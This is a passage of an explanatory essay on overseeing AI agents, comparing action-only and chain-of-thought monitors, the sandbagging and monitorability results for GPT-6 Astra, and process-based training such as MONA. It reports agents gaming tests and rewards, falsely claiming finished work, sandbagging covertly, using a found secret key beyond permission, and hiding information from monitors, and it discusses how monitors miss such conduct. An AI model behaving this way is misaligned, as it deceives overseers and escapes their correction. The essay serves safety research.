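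Averaged over the whole suite, action-only monitors did only moderately well. Monitors given only the chain of thought, with no tool calls or final answers, did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort. Monitors given everything did best. The agents were four OpenAI reasoning models, and the monitor was GPT-5 Thinking. Among the outside models, which the researchers tested only on tasks without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative chain of thought but a relatively high action-only score.

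The average is an imperfect test of the claim about offloading because in seven of the 13 evaluations the agent had no tools to offload its work to. Its only "action" was its answer. In one physics problem, the agent has to find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three ways to solve the problem, and the monitor has to find evidence that the agent used one of them. All three give the same speed, so the answer gives an action-only monitor little evidence of the method used.

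All five outcome-property evaluations gave the agent tools. Monitors that could see the agent's reasoning caught most of the misbehavior, except where the agent lacked a working tool or essential information. In those cases, the agent misbehaved by claiming to have finished the task or by failing to admit that it couldn't. Such a false claim takes no planning, and the monitor couldn't detect some genuine cases. When every tool call has failed, comparing the calls with the agent's report may be a better check than reading its reasoning.

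A better monitor can learn more from the same actions, but improving the monitor seems to help more when it can read the agent's reasoning. When OpenAI let a monitor of o4-mini think for longer, its score rose faster if it could see o4-mini's chain of thought. The researchers also asked agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The agents' replies helped the monitor less than the new reasoning they wrote before replying.

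### What the agent did and why

In one of the medical evaluations, the agent diagnoses a patient from symptoms and test results, and in some runs the prompt also includes the patient's opinion. If the agent's diagnosis matches that opinion, the final answer may not show whether the agent weighed the evidence or just agreed with the patient, but its reasoning often does. Many of the other evaluations are also meant to find out why an agent acted as it did, and actions are better evidence of what an agent did than of why.

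For some tasks, an overseer can learn enough from an agent's actions alone. If an agent deletes a company's data from cloud storage without asking, the log will show the deletion and no approval, and the overseer can respond without knowing what the agent was thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, states that highly destructive actions would usually be incriminating enough for a monitor that sees only actions.

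The system card contrasts this with sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test or task. Suppose an agent helps with safety research and runs an experiment with a poorly chosen setting. An honest mistake and a deliberate one would produce the same code, so no amount of care in reading it would settle the matter. Better monitors could have closed much of the gap in Baker and colleagues' experiment, but here the missing information isn't in the actions at all. (A pattern over many runs might raise suspicion.)

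To judge an agent's actions, an overseer also needs to know what the user asked for, because even an action that looks damning may have been allowed. In a simulation of work inside OpenAI, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. A monitor flagged this as serious because nothing in the conversation gave Astra permission to take the key. With permission, the same commands might have been routine. In OpenAI's newer tests, every monitor sees the agent's inputs, whatever else it can read.

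Taylor and colleagues describe action-only monitoring as a baseline for oversight where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but not as sufficient on its own. They regard the chain of thought as the most informative signal available today. The experts they interviewed disagreed about how much monitoring actions alone could achieve. According to UK AISI, one open question was whether watching actions, combined with measures such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. It could be enough for some harms. For example, a company can forbid an agent to delete backups without learning why it might try to. But a company can't block underperformance this way, because there is no forbidden action to look for.

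### A newer model with less to read

Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning, at the scale OpenAI then used, didn't noticeably reduce monitorability. The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are less encouraging. OpenAI ran an updated version of the same suite on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer. Monitors that saw everything also did worse at most lengths. Action-only monitors did better on Astra than on Sol, but still did much worse than monitors that could see the reasoning.

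Most of the decline came from Astra's chains of thought being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In two evaluations, the difference persisted between texts of the same length, because Astra's reasoning justified answers as if it had reached them independently, when the experimental change had influenced them. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as normal code organization, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint.

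Some readable material did move from the reasoning into the actions, which would help explain why action-only scores were better and reasoning-only scores were worse. On two evaluations, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint or the patient's opinion. But other gains had other causes. In one sabotage test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra hid them less well. In another evaluation, the difference came mostly from two mistakes the monitor made about Sol. If actions had made up for what the reasoning lost, the monitor that saw everything should have done about as well as before.

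OpenAI also tested a model instructed to misbehave and conceal it. In sabotage tasks based on the company's own software, monitors that could see actions did much better than monitors that saw only the reasoning, and a specialized monitor that saw both missed almost nothing. Guan and colleagues' averages show the opposite ranking of actions and reasoning, but the tasks differ as well as the instructions. In a separate test, where Astra was instructed to attack a decoy system, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack. Sabotage of this kind has to change something outside the model, which leaves a trace in the tool calls.

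Tests of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, gave the opposite result. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming benchmark, the monitor caught none of Astra's cases.

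The first layer of OpenAI's everyday monitoring system, which reads the full record, caught almost none of either model's underperformance on WMDP, even when nobody had asked the models to hide it. The specialized monitor could detect Sol's cases from the reasoning, so detection depends on what a monitor is designed to look for as well as what it can read. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

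Reasoning is also weaker evidence if a model can shape it on request. OpenAI tests this by giving models harmless instructions about their chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. This control seems limited, though. In another test, the models had to solve a hard mathematics problem secretly while doing a programming job, and a monitor with the full record always detected when Astra worked on the mathematics problem. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra can't hide long reasoning it needs.

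Astra needs less written reasoning than earlier models, however. UK AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes with 50% reliability, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When an agent acts without writing any reasoning, the overseer has only its actions to go on, even with permission to read everything the agent writes.

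Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't mean that Astra misbehaves more. In the simulation of internal work, which replayed 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Serious misbehavior includes deleting data and disabling monitoring systems, which tend to show up in the tool calls. Astra's lower count is therefore fairly good evidence about violations of that kind, but little evidence about quiet underperformance, which OpenAI's monitors often miss.

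### What OpenAI's own monitors read

OpenAI's main system for monitoring Astra reads the model's chain of thought as well as its inputs, tool calls and tool outputs. It covers all of Astra's tool use inside the company, including training runs and evaluations. OpenAI added similar monitoring for customers' tool use when it released the model.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers in the internal system. The first is a set of activation probes, small detectors that read the numbers inside the network while it runs. The next three are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further stage of automated investigation. People handle the response. The probes could matter most when an agent writes little or no reasoning, because they don't depend on text. However, Taylor and colleagues judge that methods based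 on a model's internal activity are promising as a backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

Outside overseers have less information. During UK AISI's tests of Astra, the interface that customers use omitted some summaries of the model's reasoning, including up to 80% of them on long simulated cyberattacks. For much of such a run, a customer would have only the agent's tool calls and final answers.

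## Can an overseer still reward steps when the steps are programs?

An overseer that rewards an agent's actions during training has more influence than a monitor that judges them afterwards, because rewarded actions become more common. Suppose a developer trains an agent to plan nurses' shifts for hospital wards. The agent reads the staffing rules and the leave requests, writes a program that searches for a good rota, runs it for three hours, and sends the best rota to the ward manager.

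Outcome-based supervision would reward the agent at the end of the month for the share of shifts that had enough nurses. Under process-based supervision, an overseer would score each step by how sensible it looked, regardless of how the month turned out. In the comments on the forum post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a strict definition of process-based supervision, under which the reward for an action can't depend on the consequences of carrying it out. The reward depends instead on an overseer's evaluation, which may draw on a written justification or a debate about the action.

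*The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organization that favoured rewarding steps, compares this approach to how engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, without having watched similar telescopes succeed. An AI system trained this way could work on questions whose answers take decades to arrive, and it would have no outcome measure to game. But someone first has to break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own.

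Rewarding steps is harder when the steps are programs. Writing the rota program is a short step that an overseer can read. Running it is also one step, but it takes three hours and returns a finished rota. An overseer who scores that step by looking at the rota is supervising an outcome again, on a smaller scale. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of training and evaluation methods, describes the boundary between evaluating steps and evaluating outcomes as "often blurred" in practice.

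### Before the run, after it, or at the end

If the rules require eleven hours of rest between shifts but the program checks each week separately, it can give a nurse a late shift on Sunday and an early one on Monday. The program can then fill every shift, while a correct one would leave two unfilled.

An overseer who scores the code before it runs might spot the missing check, and a gap-free rota can't influence the score because the code hasn't produced one yet. But faults are hard to find by reading, and automatic reviewers make mistakes too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. An agent trained with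 the strictest of these reviewers would learn to avoid a lot of correct code.

If the overseer waits for the output, it can check the rota for short rests, which may be easier than finding the fault in the code. But the score then depends partly on how good the rota looks. Whenever the overseer misses the short rests, the faulty program scores higher than the correct one. Over many rounds, training would favour programs with loopholes the overseer doesn't notice, even if the agent never set out to exploit one.

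An overseer who rewards only the final result doesn't need to read the steps, and developers rely heavily on this approach for code. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), running the code gives the most faithful reward wherever tests are available, and methods that add rewards for intermediate steps usually still rely on the final tests. Agents find ways around tests, though. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training coding agents on real projects whose later versions contained the answers. The developers removed those versions, but as the agent became more capable, it learned to recover the answers through git, the tool that stores a project's history, and they had to add a blocker. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between agents' scores on public and private evaluations grew as the agents spent more steps optimizing their code.

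The overseer can still inspect the rota to decide whether to send it to the ward, while basing the training reward only on its earlier judgement of the code. This would protect the nurses from a bad rota without teaching the agent to produce rotas that merely look good. But the agent would learn nothing from a program that turned out better than the overseer expected.

### The case for agents built from readable parts

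Christiano argued in his post that language model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In the agents of the time, such as AutoGPT, people could understand both the task each model call handled and the interfaces through which the calls communicated. An agent built this way takes steps that a person would rate highly given the goal, so it has no numerical target to game. It also gets more out of a weaker model, which Christiano thought was less likely to deceive its trainers. His argument excluded agents trained end to end, where training adjusts the whole system to raise a final score. It also excluded systems in which each model call is only a small part of a larger mechanism, as in Schuurmans's machine built from prompts.

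The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) use Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents, as their main example in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Each resident has a file of sentences that serve as its beliefs, goals and plans. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day talking to voters. Anyone who opens his file can see why he does this.

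Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also expect goals written in English to be harder to misread than numerical rewards. In one boat-racing experiment, an agent rewarded for hitting targets circled a lagoon and hit the same ones repeatedly. They argue that an agent told in English to win the race would have no reason to do this. They also don't worry much that the underlying model might have secret aims. Nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the memory file, where people could read it.

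Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an earlier estimate of about 10% for the chance that advanced AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. Their two worked examples reduce this to 1.9% and 0.05%. They had no measurements of the reductions, so both figures depend on assumed ones.

Some of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's assumptions no longer hold. Codex's model receives instructions and a list of tools with every request, so it has ample evidence that its outputs control an agent. The model in Baker and colleagues' study cheated on a task that any programmer would understand. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did expect language agents to struggle with tasks that need practice or experimentation, and they warned that this would give developers a reason to invest in reinforcement learning.

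### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano in the comments that he doubted splitting tasks into readable parts helped much, since AutoGPT didn't really work. Another commenter mentioned Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code and does worse when researchers remove any of several components. Habryka accepted this as a good example but still expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would leave little reason for the intermediate steps to stay readable.

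Ought had warned of the same danger a year earlier, writing that end-to-end training "messes with the meaning of the components". Its example was MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the world. Training adjusts all the components together to win games, so this one needn't represent the world in a way people could recognize.

Christiano and Habryka both made predictions, some of which we can now compare with the evidence from earlier sections.

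| Prediction in 2023 | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Christiano: agents may become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appears | Wrong on any strict reading. In one OpenAI training run, cheating spread to nearly every task |
| Christiano: end-to-end training will make at most a marginal difference | Wrong for reasoning. Reasoning models, trained mostly on final answers, scored about twice as high as related models on competition mathematics |
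| Christiano: trained agents will still use understandable steps and human tools, at least superficially | Mostly right so far. Agents still write ordinary commands, Python and English |
| Habryka: chain of thought will become less faithful, and internal reasoning will take over | Partly right. GPT-6 Astra writes less reasoning and can do more without it, but it still seems to need text for long problems |
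| Habryka: code for sub-problems will become less readable | Unclear |

Christiano also offered to bet that the gaps between snap judgement, chain of thought and tool use would widen. The gap between chain of thought and tool use is enormous on Koplow and colleagues' long calculations, but on the competition problems in PYMATH, Python added only about four points to GPT-5's accuracy. If a task's difficulty is fixed, the gaps close once a model can solve every problem by snap judgement. If the task can be made longer, there will always be a length at which only tool use works. None of the studies followed one task of each kind through several generations of models, so the bet is unresolved.

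A wider gap would also be less reassuring than the post implies. Tong and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of code comes from running it, so the more an agent gains from tools, the more of its work happens outside any text. That weakens Christiano's case for counting tool use as a sign that agents work in understandable pieces.

Habryka was least sure of the prediction about code and declined to bet on it. The closest thing to a direct test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They used an imperfect reward to train a model to write programs, then had experienced Python programmers judge its work. The programmers accepted 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained and 47.9% afterwards. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so the programmers gave up on following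 the logic and wrote a few tests instead. Wrong programs had typically failed the first of these tests before training, but afterwards some passed all of them. A model trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often.

This can be true even if, as Kadam found, more capable models write more maintainable code. Code may get cleaner on average while a flawed reward makes faulty programs' errors harder to spot, and an overseer cares most about the faulty programs.

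### Rewarding foresight

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method from Google DeepMind that rewards steps instead of results (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent's early actions set up an undeserved reward later. It is meant to work even if the overseer never notices the hacking.

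Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action at step *t* by the rewards from that step onwards:

*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

(Developers often give later rewards less weight.) MONA replaces everything after the first term with an approval score:

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ.

Here *a*ₜ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer understands how each step helps.

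In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems by first writing ten test cases, which another model scored for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same answer, then a program that always returned that answer. For example, it used inputs such as an empty list, for which the right count is 0, and its program always returned 0. It got high rewards but did badly on a hidden set of thorough tests. With MONA and the same scoring, it earned lower rewards but did better on the hidden tests.

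For example, suppose thorough tests score 1.0 and lead to a program that passes 60% of them, while easy tests score 0.9 and lead to one that passes them all. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the score for the tests, so it favours the easy tests, 1.9 to 1.6. MONA favours the thorough tests because it compares only the scores for the tests themselves.

The result depends on that small difference in the first score. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, why easy tests would score lower when they were also correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If the scores had been equal, MONA would have given the agent no reason to avoid easy tests. The agent also sometimes wrote a program that simply listed the expected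 answer to each test. MONA isn't meant to stop tricks that fit within a single step, so the researchers discouraged this one with a penalty for long programs.

### When the step is a program

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it could act on. By this definition, a script that runs for three hours before reporting back is one step, even if it sends a thousand emails in that time. They advise keeping each step well below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm. For programs, that means limiting running time and permissions more than code length, because a three-line script that cancels everyone's leave can do more harm than a thousand lines that only calculate.

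The overseer also has to approve the program by foresight, though it may be tempted to do a trial run first. Farquhar and colleagues found that this kind of shortcut can bring the problem back. When they based approval in another experiment on what happened after a frozen copy of a model finished the task, the agent learned to steer the copy towards the undeserved reward. If approval of the rota program depended on the rota from a trial run, training would again favour the Sunday loophole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which reproduces a third MONA experiment, treats how far approval can safely depend on outcomes as an open question.

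We could instead count the three-hour run as part of the agent's thinking. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes describes a version of process-based supervision in which the AI is sealed off from the outside world while it thinks. The finished rota would then be a proposal, which the overseer could assess before any nurse worked a shift. This seems reasonable for a program that only calculates, but the search will have tried millions of rotas and kept the one that scores best on some formula, so it can exploit a flaw in the formula much as reinforcement learning exploits a flaw in a reward. Similarly, Christiano noted in the 2023 discussion that a ban on reinforcement learning would still allow reward hacking by planning against a learned model. The overseer would therefore have to approve the formula as well as the rota.

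MONA can also make agents less capable. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that rewarding steps is guaranteed to preserve the best results only if every action the step rewards favour most is also among the best for the final outcome. An overseer who doesn't see the value of a brilliant move will steer the agent away from it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. Some newer methods give agents feedback on individual steps but derive it from results. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, derives its feedback from successful runs. Such methods may train better agents, but they lack the independence from outcomes that MONA's protection relies on.

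### Training pressure on code and files

Developers often leave the chain of thought ungraded to keep it informative, since grading can teach a model to cheat without mentioning it, as in Baker and colleagues' second experiment. Code and files can't be left ungraded, because they are the product. Tests grade the code and users judge the documents, so an overseer who relies on the code or documents is reading text that training has already shaped.

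Leaving a file's wording ungraded might not stop an agent from hiding information in it either. In a further MONA experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the agent hid the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and this difference affected its decisions. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still encoded it. The reward for the later decision encouraged the encoding, and training with MONA prevented it.

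Rewarding code for looking clear could still improve it. The same program can usually be written in many ways, and a reward could favour short functions and sensible names without making the program work any worse for the user. But names and comments mostly have no effect on what the code does, so a model can change them freely to get a better score from a judge. Moon and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that such features affect model judges' assessments, including comments claiming that an expert wrote the code or that it is correct.

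Training experiments show similar weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) reports that rewarding only a clean result from an automatic checker led to reward hacking, so the researchers added tests of whether the code worked. Kadam compared trained models with the simpler method of generating several programs and keeping the best. The trained models were clearly better only on the number of issues counted by the analyzers used in their training. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on a judge's scores of its reasoning developed an informal, self-questioning style, which the judge may have wrongly scored as careful reasoning.

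In these studies the reward raised the score more reliably than it raised quality, but none of the models had a plan it needed to hide. Farquhar and colleagues describe what might happen if one did. If an agent has discovered that it can make money by phishing, and training penalizes it whenever a scanner finds malicious code, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The overseer could then no longer rely on the scanner to detect malicious code, because it had used the scanner's results as a reward.

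Rewarding code for how well a reader can predict its behavior might be safer. The overseer could show the program to a separate model, ask it to predict what the program will do with several new inputs, run the program on those inputs in a sealed environment, and reward the agent when the predictions are right. A misleading comment would then lower the agent's reward. But a program with a hidden trigger could still pass if none of the chosen inputs set it off.
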